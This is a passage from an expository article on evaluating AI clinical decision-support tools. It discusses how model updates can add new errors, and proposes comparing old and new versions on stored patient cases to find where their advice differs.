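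Even a complete count wouldn't show that the tool caused the rise, because an outbreak of malaria could have the same effect. A network could solve this by running a permanent trial in which a small, randomly chosen group of clinicians works without the tool. If the tool seems to work well, though, some clinicians will object to being in that group.

### Why a new model reopens the question

Agweyu and colleagues published their results 14 months after enrolling the first patient, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and ChatGPT-5.2. They describe their findings as a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to reason better and more safely. That is likely, but the trial provides no evidence for it.

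Parts of the system other than the model can also change. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* examines an earlier version of AI Consult, in which clinicians had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. The version in the trial ran automatically while they typed. The two versions share a name, but a clinician who never pressed the button would have received advice only from the trial version.

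An update can lower the overall error rate and still introduce new errors. Suppose the old version is wrong in 5% of cases and the new one in 3%, but a third of the new version's errors are in cases that the old one got right. The update helps three patients in every 100 and harms one. Clinicians who have learned where the old version was unreliable won't know to look for the new errors.

A hospital could avoid this by keeping the version that the trial tested, but it would miss improvements, and companies eventually withdraw old models. Repeating the trial for each update is also impractical, because the results would usually arrive after the next update.

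A cheaper method is to run both versions on stored cases and review only those where the advice differs. If the advice changes in 500 of 10,000 cases, clinicians can check those 500 for dangerous changes, such as a missing dose reduction. They would first have to run the old version twice, because some plans change even when nothing has been updated, as GPT-5.2's cancer plans did. This comparison can't show that patients will do better, and it can't find errors that both versions share. Someone must also judge whether the plans are right, so a hospital that chose its system purely on trial results would still need a way to check individual plans.
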